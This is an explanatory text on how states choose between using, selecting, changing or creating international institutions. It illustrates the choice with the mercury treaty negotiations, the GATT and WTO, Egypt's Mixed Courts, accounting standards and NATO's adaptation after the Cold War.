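# Choosing among using, adapting, replacing or creating international institutions

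## The four choices and how to tell them apart

International institutional choice is how states decide where to handle a problem that crosses their borders. They can take it to a body that already deals with such matters, choose among several bodies that might handle it, change the rules of an existing body, or create a new one. Political scientists study this decision separately from what states negotiate about, because where states negotiate affects who takes part and what they can agree on. Governments now face this decision over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

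Mercury is a useful first case because a UN secretariat listed the options before governments chose. Mercury is toxic and persists in the environment, and in 2007 traders were selling up to 3,500 tonnes of it a year. In February 2007, the Governing Council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that its existing work on mercury was not enough and asked a working group of governments to compare the alternatives.

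Governments could leave the matter with UNEP's mercury programme, which worked through voluntary partnerships. They could move it to the Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management (SAICM), a voluntary framework whose plan of action already covered mercury. They could widen the Stockholm Convention, a treaty against persistent organic pollutants, which are poisons that break down very slowly. Or they could write a new treaty.

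Delegates disagreed widely when the group first met, in Bangkok in November 2007. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad hoc Open-ended Working Group on Mercury* (2007), one speaker wanted to amend the Stockholm Convention to cover mercury, lead and cadmium, worrying that a new legal instrument would take too long. Another wanted only voluntary measures, and some said a lasting solution needed globally binding rules. The secretariat of the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, pointed out that Basel already had provisions on moving mercury waste across borders.

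States eventually wrote the new treaty, the Minamata Convention of 2013. It regulates the whole life cycle of mercury, while lead and cadmium stayed under regional agreements and voluntary approaches, according to *The Incremental Approach to Governing Mercury*, a brief from the environmental policy institute IISD.

### Institutions, organizations and informal bodies

An international institution is a set of rules agreed among states, such as the Stockholm Convention or the G20, with or without an organization to run it. The term "intergovernmental organization" is narrower and means a body that states have founded, usually by treaty, with members, organs and a secretariat (its permanent staff). Researchers need more precise criteria to count these bodies. Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, a data set covering 1815 to 2014, includes only those with at least three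 member states. The project's earlier *IGO codebook v2.1* also required a plenary session at least once every ten years and a permanent secretariat with a headquarters.

*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines an informal body as a high-level association of three or more states that share explicit expectations and meet repeatedly, but have no treaty or permanent staff. The paper identifies 149 of these bodies. One is the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members follow a common export policy for missile technology without being legally required to. Another is the G20, which has a rotating chair instead of a secretariat.

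Some bodies do not fall clearly on one side. The data set comes with 235 close calls. The Asia-Pacific Group has a secretariat but no treaty, while the Euro-Group has a treaty but no secretariat. UNEP is also hard to classify, because the UN founded it without a separate treaty among states. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, point out that the usual definition leaves out organizations set up by other organizations.

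In *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance*, Abbott and Faude (2020) group informal bodies with networks of national officials and public-private partnerships as "low-cost institutions", which take little money or effort to set up, run, change and leave. These institutions work well for many purposes but are poorly suited to making and enforcing binding commitments.

The status quo is whatever institutions exist when a new problem arises. Often one of them is focal, meaning most states would turn to it first.

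### Use, Select, Change, Create

The standard classification comes from Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013), in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, who sort the possible responses into four.

Use means handling the problem in the focal institution under its existing rules. When an unknown virus such as SARS appears, states refer it to the World Health Organization without first calling a conference to decide who should deal with it.

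Select means picking one of several existing bodies that could handle the problem. For example, when NAFTA, the regional free trade agreement, was in force, a government with a North American trade dispute could take it either there or to the World Trade Organization. We can expect forum shopping in such cases, in which each side pushes for the body most likely to give it the result it wants.

Change means altering the higher-order rules of an existing body, such as its treaty, mandate, membership or voting. EU governments have done this each time they revised the Union's founding treaties.

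Creating means founding a new institution. Jupille and colleagues expect this to be rare, and most likely after a breakdown or in a major crisis. Their example is the institutions that states founded after the Second World War, including the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

They also put the four choices in the order states try them. States satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best, so they create a new institution only when the other three choices have failed. Abbott and Faude think this makes creation look too much like a last resort, because states can create low-cost institutions.

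Under this scheme, continuing UNEP's mercury programme would have counted as Use, moving mercury into SAICM as Select, and amending the Stockholm Convention as Change. Adopting the Minamata Convention counted as Create.

### Where the lines blur

A choice counts as Change rather than Use if states alter higher-order rules, which are rules about the body itself, such as who belongs to it, what it may deal with and how it decides. An EU regulation is Use because governments make it under the existing treaties, while a revision of those treaties is Change. Small adjustments that members make as they learn what works also count as Use.

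This test does not depend on the size of the effect. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already lists. Such an adjustment is Use, even if it costs an industry a lot of money, because the treaty already gives the parties the power to make it. Under the clause reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment binds every party, normally six months after the parties receive notice of it. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and the 1997 amendment needed twenty ratifications to take effect on schedule. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the parties made both kinds of change at a single meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992.

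Some institutional changes happen without any decision. Faude and Karlsrud (2025), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times*, describe drift, in which the rules stay the same but their effect changes because circumstances have changed. Someone who reads only treaty texts would record this as Use and miss that the institution had lost much of its influence over what states do.

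No comparable test separates Change from Create, as Jupille and colleagues acknowledge. States never start from scratch, so any new body also alters the wider set of institutions around it. A mercury protocol to the Stockholm Convention would have been a borderline case. UNEP's *Report on implementation options, including legal, procedural and logistical aspects* (2008) describes it as a legally separate treaty with its own governing body, which would have left the Stockholm parties' existing duties unchanged. Those features fit Create. But only the Stockholm parties could have launched the negotiations, and only by consensus, and the protocol could have shared the convention's institutional arrangements. That looks much more like Change. For predicting the outcome, the Stockholm parties' control matters more than the legal form because they could have stopped the protocol, though a lawyer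 working out a state's obligations would go by the form.

States replace an institution when they create a new one and close or empty the old one that did the same job. (Jupille and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any creation that puts new governing rules in the place of old ones.) NAFTA's three members replaced it with a new agreement in 2020 but carried over much of the old text, so one could argue for calling it Change. Minamata did not replace the Stockholm or Basel Convention, which both continued beside it. States often create low-cost institutions to work alongside older ones. An article at E-International Relations gives the example of the Australia Group, which states set up so that national experts could deal with one another on technical matters that the chemical and biological weapons treaties left open.

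### What the choice fixes

States live for years with the rules of the option they choose. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, identify five features in which institutions differ: membership, scope, centralization, control and flexibility. The choice determines who is a member, who sets the agenda, how votes are counted, which staff do the work and how binding the result is. The mercury options differed on nearly all of these, and UNEP set out the differences before governments decided.

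| | Voluntary framework in SAICM | Protocol to the Stockholm Convention | New convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who launches the talks | SAICM's conference, at the request of UNEP's Governing Council | The Stockholm parties, by consensus | UNEP's Governing Council |
| Who does the work | SAICM governs; other bodies implement, as SAICM probably lacks the capacity | Stockholm secretariat, UNEP or both support the talks | UNEP convenes the talks; negotiators design the rest |
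| Legal force | None | Binding treaty | Binding treaty |
| Time | About three years | Depends on scope; the parties meet only every two years | The Stockholm Convention took almost six years from first session to entry into force |

The Zero Mercury Working Group, a coalition of campaigners, objected that only parties to the Stockholm Convention might be able to join a protocol to it, whereas any state could join a free-standing treaty. This mattered because the United States was taking part in the mercury talks but had not ratified the convention.

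Control of the agenda mattered too. UNEP warned that a debate on mercury would force the Stockholm parties to reorder their priorities for their May 2009 meeting and might crowd out other business. If they didn't decide then, the protocol would be delayed until the next meeting two years later, unless they set up a group to work on it in between.

### Costs, vetoes and ways out

Transaction costs are the costs of negotiating, ratifying, monitoring and enforcing an arrangement. They help explain why states put up with poor institutions. *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022) argues that a government's willingness to take on the extra work of reform depends on whether it expects others to do the same.

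Sunk investment is the money, staff, procedures and trust that states have already put into an institution and cannot recover elsewhere. A secretariat's knowledge of its files is a typical example.

A veto is the power to stop a decision alone. A consensus rule gives one to every member, however small.

An outside option is what a state can obtain if it leaves or bypasses an institution. A government that expected another party to the Stockholm Convention to veto its proposal could ask UNEP's Governing Council for a new treaty instead. The veto gave less bargaining power when that alternative looked more attractive.

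Institutional capture occurs when some states or interests control a body's agenda and keep it from serving others. The states that lose out then have a reason to look for an alternative, even if the body is competent.

### Questions to answer before choosing or predicting

1. What does the problem need done? UNEP's Governing Council listed seven priorities for mercury, from cutting emissions to storing the metal safely, and the priorities did not all need the same kind of rule. UNEP's secretariat suggested that a narrow treaty might hold only those measures that governments could not carry out without a legal mandate, with voluntary measures for the rest. Low-cost institutions can spread information and set common standards. Even their defenders, on Faude and Karlsrud's account, concede that they do badly where states are tempted to cheat and others would struggle to notice.

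2. Which bodies exist, and does the problem fall within their mandates? The answer can be open to argument. Supporters of the Stockholm route could say that any mercury people release may turn into methylmercury, which behaves like a persistent organic pollutant. Opponents could reply that the parties would first have to add the chemical to the convention's lists. A search limited to formal organizations will also miss informal bodies that already work on the matter.

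3. Who can block? This has to be worked out separately for each option, since a state may hold a veto in one body and have no seat in another. Formal organizations mostly require consensus or a very large majority to amend their treaties, Faude and Karlsrud note, so Change usually faces more possible blockers than Use does.

4. How long can states wait? An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol normally takes effect in six months. The Minamata Convention entered into force in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Convention's effectiveness*, ten years after UNEP's Governing Council called for a review of the options. Governments in a hurry can also begin with something voluntary and harden it later. They did this with prior informed consent, the procedure by which a country decides whether to accept imports of certain hazardous chemicals. It began under a voluntary code and a set of UNEP guidelines,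 and the Rotterdam Convention later made it law.

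## Searching outward from the body that already exists

According to Jupille and colleagues, states try the four choices in the order Use, Select, Change, Create because governments have limited foresight. Officials who face a new problem rarely know every body that might handle it, and they can only guess how a new organization would behave in twenty years, so they begin with what they have. This explanation assumes bounded rationality, which means that people pursue their aims sensibly but with limited information, time and ability to calculate.

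### How the search runs

The theory covers problems on which states already have something to gain by cooperating, and it concerns only which institution they will use. States start with the focal institution. If its results are above the minimum they will accept, they stop there, even if something better is available. Otherwise they go on to the next option in the order, and stop at the first acceptable one.

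At each stage, states compare the current option with the threshold, not with later options, which they have hardly examined. As satisficers, they take the first option that meets the threshold, so if they stop at Use, they need to know only its value. An optimizer would need to know the values of all four options to choose the best one.

In *How States Cooperate*, a review of the book, Tsingou (2014) lists three reasons why states move along the sequence. The established arrangement may be inadequate, the existing institution may be unwilling to take on the issue, or it may be unable to adapt.

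States consider their options in order, from the most familiar to the riskiest. *International institutional choice* (2013), the chapter that sets out the theory, argues that the worse the existing institutions suit a problem, the more likely states are to take up more demanding and riskier options. Member governments know roughly how the focal body will handle a new problem, but a treaty revision may have unintended effects, and a new body has no record to judge it by.

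This ordering is doubtful for the low-cost institutions that Abbott and Faude describe, which also require members to give up less sovereignty than treaty-based bodies do. States that try the least demanding options first should consider a new informal group before a treaty amendment, so for some problems Create would come before Change.

### A worked example

Suppose the four options have the invented net values in the table, after subtracting set-up and running costs. The second row shows the values after a shock to the existing bodies, perhaps because the problem has grown beyond what their rules allow them to handle.

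| | Use | Select | Change | Create | Optimizer's choice | Satisficer's choice (threshold 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | Create | Use |
| After the shock | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | Create | Change |

Before the shock, the optimizer creates a new institution because that option has the highest value, 10. The satisficer looks at Use, finds that its value of 6 is above the threshold of 5, and stops without learning that creating an institution would have given it 4 more points.

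After the shock, Use at 3 and Select at 4 both fall short. The satisficer goes on to Change, finds 8, and stops again, although creating a new institution would be worth 2 points more. It still ends up better off than before the shock, with 8 instead of 6. A mediocre institution can keep states from a better option for longer than a bad one can, because a bad one prompts them to search for alternatives.

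The two kinds of chooser also react to different events. Suppose Use stays at 6 while a new plan raises the value of Create from 10 to 20. The satisficer does nothing, because it stops searching before it reaches Create. If the theory is right, states should change course when their present institution fails, not merely because a better alternative appears. This prediction is a sharper test of the theory than the observation that institutions last.

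States' continued use of an existing institution is weak evidence that they searched outward from it, because an optimizing state might make the same choice. Suppose evaluating the other three options would take effort worth 5 points, and switching could gain at most 4. An optimizer would then stay with the existing institution too. To distinguish outward search from optimizing, a researcher needs evidence of what officials knew, what they considered and in what order.

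### Rational design and path dependence

The rational design approach treats states as optimizers. In this account, governments survey the possible arrangements, work out where each would lead, and reason back from the best outcome to the step that gets them there. Game theorists call this backward induction.

In an example from *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) imagine German industry dumping chemicals in the Ruhr and harming the Dutch downstream. Excluding Germany from an agreement would not solve the problem. A treaty that relied on sanctions would also fail, because polluters would expect to be sanctioned and refuse to join. Anticipating these failures, the downstream states would offer to pay the polluter to stop. The approach therefore predicts an institution with a scope wide enough to include such payments.

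Their project tested sixteen conjectures of this kind in eight case studies. The conjectures linked design features, such as how centralized a body is, to features of the problem, such as how many states it involves or how strongly they are tempted to cheat. Nearly 70 percent of the findings strongly supported the conjectures, and about 11 percent strongly contradicted them. One conjecture, that states restrict membership more when enforcement is harder, failed in all three cases that addressed it.

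These results concern the form that institutions take and offer little evidence on whether states should have been designing an institution at all. Jupille and colleagues, including Duncan Snidal, who also led the earlier project, object that rational design treats whatever arrangement exists as roughly the best available. It also implies that states will move quickly and directly to an efficient new arrangement when a new problem appears, which Jupille and colleagues think seldom happens.

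Path dependence is the opposite view. States' earlier choices limit what they can sensibly choose now, because staff, habits and expectations have grown up around those choices. In the extreme version of this view, states have their current institutions because of where they started, and deliberate design plays almost no part. According to an essay at E-International Relations, historical institutionalism, the school that studies such effects, does not depend on any particular theory of how people decide.

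In the example, path dependence changes the values of the options. If every year of working with the focal institution added half a point to Use, then after eight years Use would be worth 10, as much as Create, and even an optimizer would have no reason to leave. The satisficer, by contrast, stays because it has stopped looking. Both mechanisms produce institutions that last, so it is impossible to tell from an institution's age alone which one was at work.

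Jupille and colleagues place their theory between rational design and path dependence, and admit that both extremes are caricatures. In their account, states choose for reasons but start from the institutions that already exist. Tsingou credits the theory with overcoming the limits of rational design without accepting the determinism of path dependence.

### What the theory predicts

States can be expected to use existing institutions far more often than they adapt, replace or create them, and to take small steps before large ones when they are dissatisfied. Creation should be rare, slow and difficult, and tied to breakdown or crisis.

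Limited foresight should also affect bargaining, in two opposite ways. When a new arrangement would benefit everyone and there is little dispute over shares, governments may miss a deal that fully informed negotiators would have reached easily. When the shares are very unequal, governments may agree sooner than expected because they can't yet tell who will lose. In their book's *Conclusion*, Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013) report cases in which states agreed fairly easily when they did not know how unevenly the effects would fall, then fought over changing the arrangement later.

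A handful of cases cannot establish that Use is the most common choice. That would require listing new problems as they arose, including the many that an existing body absorbed without anyone noticing there was a choice, and counting how often states took each option. The book's cases, mostly remarkable institutions, can show how creation and reform happened and how long they took.

### The Mixed Courts of Egypt

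Foreigners in nineteenth-century Egypt could answer to their own consuls' courts under Ottoman grants called the capitulations. A claimant had to sue in the defendant's court, so a merchant with debtors of four nationalities might have to sue in four courts. The arrangement came under strain as trade grew and Alexandria's population rose from some 40,000 early in the century to 280,000 by 1873.

Merchants had long chosen among these courts. LSE's *Semi-colonial institutions and legal plurality in Egypt* (2024) summarizes research by Cihan Artunç and Mohamed Saleh, who found that local non-Muslims went to European courts when business, proximity or contracts with Europeans made it convenient, not because European law was inherently more efficient. No single court system became the main one for commerce.

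Merchants were calling for a common system by the middle of the century. The Egyptian statesman Nubar Pasha proposed new courts in 1867 and widened the proposal two years later. After long negotiations among the trading powers, the Mixed Courts opened in Alexandria and Cairo in 1876 with both foreign and Egyptian judges. Jupille and colleagues call them the world's first international tribunals for commercial disputes.

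The case fits the claim that creation is slow and comes after existing options have failed. About a quarter of a century passed between the first calls and the first hearings, in a city where anyone with an unpaid bill could see the cost of the old system. The case fits the claim about crisis less well, because the pressure came from a long boom rather than a collapse.

The courts survived the British occupation of 1882, the First World War and the Great Depression, and closed in 1949. They grew from 25 judges to 70 by their fiftieth anniversary, and in the mid-1920s they were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year. Jupille and colleagues classify the founding of the courts as Create, and they find both Use and Change in the decades after it, when the place of English beside French in the courts became an issue. One would expect this pattern if states, having built an acceptable institution,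 went back to starting from what they had.

The case cannot show that limited foresight caused the delay, because governments that understood what was at stake could have taken just as long to agree. The historian David Todd explains the courts as a compromise between European empires and the Egyptian government. Britain was using its own extraterritorial courts to encourage legal reform in the Ottoman world, while France was expanding its legal privileges to dominate and exploit Egypt economically. On that account, France had good reason to keep a system that merchants found intolerable. Jupille and colleagues connect French policy with aversion to risk, but a government will stall whether it fears losing a privilege or cannot foresee the outcome. Determining which explanation applies to France would require diplomatic records of what French ministers expected from the new courts.

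### The trade organization that failed, the GATT and the WTO

After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization (ITO) to work alongside the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They negotiated its charter at Havana in 1947 and 1948, but the charter never came into force. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, attributes this mainly to opposition within the United States, which led the Truman administration to stop seeking congressional approval by the end of 1950.

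Governments were left with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a set of tariff cuts and trading rules they had meant to be temporary. A later plan for an Organization for Trade Cooperation to administer the agreement also failed, but governments kept negotiating under the GATT in successive rounds. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s added codes on non-tariff barriers, such as product standards and government purchasing rules. The Uruguay Round added services and intellectual property, and ended with the creation of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995.

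*Building Theseus' ship* (2013), the book's chapter on this history, examines why states turned down a strong trade organization in 1948 but accepted a rather similar one in 1995. It argues that the GATT, which states deliberately kept as weak as they could, turned out to be good enough for most of the time in between. This is the book's best evidence for small steps, because for more than forty years governments dealt with new trade problems mainly by adding to an agreement they already had.

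The GATT's origin fits the theory less well. A search outward from the status quo should begin with modest options and reach an ambitious new organization last, yet in the 1940s governments first tried to create the International Trade Organization (ITO) and were left with the more modest GATT. The theory can accommodate this, since it expects governments to create institutions after a breakdown, and the 1930s and the war had broken the trading system. But the ITO's failure still has to be explained. Toye finds the main cause in American domestic politics, and Congress was not judging whether the GATT was good enough for the trading world as a whole.

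Rational design can also explain the long gap. The early rounds dealt mainly with tariff cuts, which are easy to check, so a light agreement may have suited them. By the 1980s, many more governments were taking part, and they were bargaining over services and domestic regulation. A stronger organization might have become worthwhile only then. This explanation and the one from satisficing predict the same sequence of events. They differ on whether officials in, say, 1965 weighed a stronger organization and judged it not worthwhile, or hardly considered one.

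The WTO is also hard to classify. Its creation in 1995 could count as Change, because much of the GATT continued inside it, or as Create, because a new treaty founded a new organization. The chapter's title refers to a similar puzzle, the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one until all were new. Classifying the WTO as Create makes it a counterexample to the prediction that new institutions follow crises, since the world trading system had not collapsed, while classifying it as Change makes it another example of states building on what they have. An analyst who classifies the case after seeing the outcome can therefore choose the label that fits the theory.

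### Accounting standards

Accounting standards are the rules by which firms calculate and disclose their profits, costs, assets and debts. When these rules differ between countries, investors can't easily compare companies across borders. The book's chapter *Institutional choice in global accounting governance* (2013) lists poor rules and lax enforcement among the major causes of disasters from the 1929 stock market crash to Enron's bankruptcy.

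Four bodies had worked on the problem by the end of the 1970s. The United Nations and the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had taken up disclosure by multinational companies. The European Community was using directives to harmonize company accounts. The International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), a private body founded by the accountancy profession, was issuing standards that no government had to follow.

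With several candidates and no focal institution, the search should begin at Select, and states should change the chosen body only if it proves inadequate. Jupille and colleagues find roughly this pattern in accounting. The IASC prevailed over its rivals, and its members and supporters then rebuilt it as the International Accounting Standards Board in 2001 (Botzem and Quack 2009). In the book's terms, this was Select followed by Change. Governments did not found an intergovernmental organization for accounting, although the stakes might have justified one.

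This case is the clearest match between the predicted order and the actual one. It also extends the theory beyond states, because professional bodies, companies and market regulators did much of the choosing and the body chosen was private. Mattli and Büthe's *Global Private Governance* (2006) describes how private bodies can make rules that others follow because they recognize those bodies' authority.

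But the choice also had winners and losers. *Contested rules and shifting boundaries* (2005), a history of international accounting standards, describes an "Anglo-Saxon counterweight" to the European Community's project. British and American accounting differed from the continental European tradition, and Jupille and colleagues themselves discuss the conflict over who would gain and the uneven spread of accounting expertise. The order of events doesn't show whether those who backed the IASC settled for a body that was good enough or picked the one whose standards suited them best, as an optimizer would.

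*The Choice of International Institutions* (Jupille and Snidal 2008), a working paper dated July 2006, set out an early version of the theory and announced a companion paper applying it to financial reporting. The accounting case had therefore been part of the project for years before the book appeared. Because it developed alongside the theory, it is a good illustration but a weaker test than a case the researchers had never examined.

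### Does the threshold explain anything?

The main objection to the theory is that it is circular. Nobody can see the threshold until states have chosen, so whether an institution was above or below it has to be inferred from whether states kept it or left. "Good enough" then means no more than "what states kept".

The worked example shows how serious this is, because some threshold fits whatever the states do. With the values before the shock, a threshold of 6 or less leads to Use, one above 6 and up to 7 to Select, one above 7 and up to 8 to Change, and one above 8 and up to 10 to Create.

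Following the same states over time removes part of the problem. States that were content with Use at 6 have a threshold of 6 or lower. If they respond to the shock by skipping a Change worth 8 and going straight to Create, the same threshold cannot explain both choices. A defender of the theory would need evidence, other than the choice itself, that the threshold had risen in the meantime. This approach still requires independent estimates of the values, which are difficult to make.

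A better reply is to replace the threshold with indicators that anyone can record before the choice. The theory allows for this because *International institutional choice* bases its prediction on how well existing institutions suit the problem, which an analyst can judge without knowing what happens next. The three reasons in Tsingou's review are a start. An analyst can check whether a body's mandate covers the problem, whether its governing organ has refused to take it up, and whether its rules let it adapt over the objections of a few members.

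Other indicators would come from the problem itself. In Egypt around 1860, one could have counted how many courts a creditor had to go through to recover debts from a single failed business. For trade, one could have estimated what share of the barriers facing exporters lay outside the GATT's rules. In accounting, one could have checked whether the main stock exchanges accepted any common set of standards from foreign firms.

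The analyst would also have to fix the cut-off in advance, for instance by setting it on one group of past cases and applying it unchanged to another. The second group should include problems where the focal body did badly and states did nothing, since a history of famous institutions leaves these out. Koremenos and colleagues recognized a similar danger in their own results, since a factor that seems to produce a design feature may also be present where the feature never appeared. They wrote their conjectures before the case studies began, so the failure of their membership conjecture is informative. They also warned that a conjecture revised to fit the findings is exploratory until it holds up in other cases.

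A further difficulty is that each state in a group has its own threshold. Suppose Use has fallen to 3 and one government would accept 2. If the body decides by consensus, that government can block any change, and the others will appear satisfied even though they want one. Jupille and colleagues discuss limited rationality largely as if there were one decision-maker, and hold that bargaining among many makes the limits more severe. That may be so, but in this example the voting rule prevents change, and an analyst who measured only the average member's satisfaction would wrongly predict a change.

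Fixed indicators would make the theory testable. It would be wrong about a problem if states founded a new body while the focal one was doing well by the agreed measures, or if they drew up and compared all the options before deciding whether the existing body was adequate. The mercury talks come close to the second case. UNEP's Governing Council first found the status quo inadequate, as the theory predicts, but governments then compared the alternatives side by side and chose a new treaty without a collapse forcing them to. For mercury, at least, the threshold explains when states began to search, while rational design better describes how they searched.

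## Counting the costs of negotiation, sunk investment and delay

Governments comparing their options, as they did over mercury, need to know what each one would cost. An existing body has an advantage even if officials foresee everything, because keeping an institution usually costs less than building one. Economists first used transaction costs to explain business firms, and in the 1980s political scientists began using them to explain why states keep institutions after the conditions that produced them have disappeared.

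### From the firm to the international regime

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, when people could in principle buy every piece of work on the market, and why there isn't just one enormous firm. He answered that buying on the market has costs, such as those of finding a supplier and agreeing on terms. A firm avoids some of these costs but adds others as it grows.

Trachtman (1997), in *The Theory of the Firm and the Theory of the International Economic Organization*, asks the same two questions about bodies such as the World Trade Organization. His hypothesis is that states use and design institutions to get the largest net gain:

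net gain = transaction gains − (transaction losses + transaction costs)

A transaction here is a deal between governments, such as a mutual promise to cut tariffs. The deal itself produces gains and losses, and reaching and running it creates transaction costs. Trachtman concedes that the full formula may be too difficult to apply outside narrow settings. He also rejects general calls for "strong" international institutions, because the best institutional form depends on the deal.

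Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's approach, argued that people choose different forms of organization for different kinds of deal mainly to save on these costs. A one-off purchase from a stranger needs little more than a price. Two parties who deal with each other for years and have made investments that would be useless elsewhere need rules for settling disputes. Yarbrough and Yarbrough (1990), in *International institutions and the new economics of organization*, cite Williamson's standard for judging these forms, which is stricter than satisficing: a flawed form of organization is still the best choice if nobody can describe a better one that is feasible.

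Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) applies the argument to states. It illustrates Coase's later work on pollution with a paint factory whose soot dirties the clothes drying in a laundry's yard. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. If the law makes the factory liable, the factory spends the $10,000. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, and both come out $5,000 ahead. Either way, the soot is stopped for $10,000, and the law affects only who pays.

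Coase's result requires clear rules of liability, perfect information and bargaining without transaction costs. Keohane points out that world politics meets none of these conditions, so states will often miss deals that would benefit all of them. He explains international regimes, which are sets of agreed principles, rules and procedures, as a remedy. Regimes can seldom enforce anything, but their members know more about one another, can reach further agreements more easily and lose more by breaking a promise. Keohane's earlier article, *The demand for international regimes* (1982), adds that states want regimes more as the issues between them become more entangled, and that members have a reason to keep a regime that supplies good information.

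Maintaining an institution is easier than creating one because founders have to settle the membership, voting rule and budget before they receive any benefit, whereas later governments only have to keep it running. Keohane applied this argument mainly to American power. The United States may have been crucial in founding the post-war economic regimes, but other states could help to maintain them after its dominance had faded.

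Keohane cautions that an institution's usefulness doesn't show that it is the best option, because one that states never built might have worked as well or better. He also warns that very easy bargaining can be a problem when more than two parties are involved. If bargaining takes no time or effort, someone can always break up a coalition by offering one of its members a better deal, and under some conditions the parties never settle. Some friction therefore helps hold agreements together, which matters when a proposed body is easy to join and leave.

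### What past spending can and cannot justify

Suppose an international secretariat has spent $50 million on a system through which governments report chemical emissions, and states now want reports on one more chemical. Extending the system would cost $2 million, and building a separate one would cost $12 million. The $10 million saving is a sound reason to use the existing body. The $50 million is irrelevant to the choice because states can't recover it either way.

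Now suppose the old system can't handle the new data, and the secretariat would have to rebuild it for $12 million. That would eliminate the saving. An official who still argues for the existing body because of the $50 million already spent is committing the sunk-cost fallacy, since past investment matters only if it makes the next task cheaper or better.

Sunk investment is also a poor predictor of which institutions last. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, points out that it cannot explain why NATO survived the Cold War while the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact did not. She also warns against inferring that members thought an institution worth keeping from the fact that they kept it. That inference is circular, and the satisficing threshold has the same problem.

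Keeping an existing institution also spares states from having to agree on a replacement, when each will press for the version that suits it best. Wallander notes that they may fail to agree and have to accept something worse. Members can therefore have good reason to keep a body even if its staff and equipment would be of little use for the new task.

### Which of NATO's assets carried over

Wallander uses Williamson's idea of asset specificity to predict when an institution can take on a new problem. A specific asset suits one relationship, place or purpose, while a general asset is useful for many. American naval bases in the western Pacific were specific assets, valuable after the Cold War only if a new threat arose within their reach. Aircraft carriers were more general because they could sail elsewhere. States face a trade-off because a specific asset does its job better but loses more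 of its value when the job changes.

An institution's assets are its rules, norms and procedures. Wallander classes two kinds as general: ways for members to share information, and basic procedures for discussing issues, making decisions and carrying them out. If these general assets are good, members can adapt the institution to a new problem with little effort. Its specific assets help only if they fit that problem.

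By 1990, NATO had some arrangements specific to the Soviet threat and others with more general uses. Its members had built it to deter a Soviet attack, but also to keep the peace among themselves, and above all to rearm West Germany without frightening its neighbours. Wallander predicted that they would drop the specific arrangements, put the general ones to new uses, and build on those that reduced mistrust among themselves. She also described evidence that would count against her prediction, such as NATO having survived by turning its anti-Soviet forces and strategy to new purposes.

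| NATO asset | Type | What happened after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| The North Atlantic Council and its habits of consultation | General | Members used them to decide on operations in Bosnia and Kosovo |
| The integrated military command | General | Its staff planned and ran the new missions, with fewer headquarters |
| Multinational forces and civilian control of the military | Specific to mistrust among members | Members extended them to former adversaries |
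| Nuclear weapons based in Europe | Specific to the Soviet threat | NATO cut its deployed theatre weapons by 80 percent |
| Large forces stationed forward in West Germany | Specific to the Soviet threat | The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000 |

The general assets were often routine procedures. Under the "silence procedure", the secretary-general's office circulates a proposal and goes ahead unless a member objects. Governments had become reluctant to object, so most of these proposals passed. For a military operation, the Council asked the Military Committee for a plan, and member governments then debated it and decided. This planning procedure worked for Bosnia much as it had for a possible war with the Soviet Union.

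NATO's technical standards carried over too. In 1994 NATO began the Partnership for Peace to train with countries outside the alliance, many of them former Soviet allies. The armies couldn't train together unless their fuel hoses fit, so NATO had to share specifications it had kept secret from these countries for forty years. One American official told Wallander that without NATO's shared standards "the nozzles would not fit", and allied forces could not have acted together in Bosnia or Kosovo.

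NATO members' forces had prepared to hold a line in Germany, but Bosnia required light, mobile troops trained in peacekeeping. In 1992 and 1993 the alliance's political and military leaders were also reluctant to act outside its mission of collective defence. NATO declared its new strategy in 1991 but had no peacekeeping force on the ground until after the Dayton peace agreement of November 1995. Its general assets gave members a starting point, but they still needed years to build those specific to peacekeeping.

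The timing also limits how much the theory explains. Officials told Wallander that until about 1993 NATO survived through inertia, American commitment and a general feeling that it must not disappear. Its assets can explain how it later adapted, but it first had to last long enough to do so. Wallander accepts that American power was necessary but denies that it was sufficient. She notes that the European Union also adapted successfully in the 1990s, although the United States was at best indifferent to it.

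Wallander's evidence comes from NATO documents and interviews with fifteen American officials and one analyst. Many of them had worked on the changes they described, and none spoke for a European government. She acknowledges that a single institution that adapted can't show what happens to institutions with different assets. *When NATO adapts*, a University of Texas dissertation on how the alliance responds to crises, finds it adaptive compared with other international institutions. It also finds that the adaptations had mixed success and that NATO can adapt only within limited periods.

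To make predictions with Wallander's distinction between general and specific assets, an analyst has to classify the assets before knowing which ones survived. One way is to cross out the name of the problem in a written procedure and see whether the procedure still makes sense. NATO's steps for requesting and approving a military plan pass this test, but a plan to defend the German border does not. In the mercury case, the Stockholm Convention's meetings and secretariat would have been general assets, while its criteria for listing persistent organic pollutants were more specific.

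### Ten years of costs and benefits

The following example combines these costs. All the figures are invented, and a benefit in year ten counts as much as one in year one.

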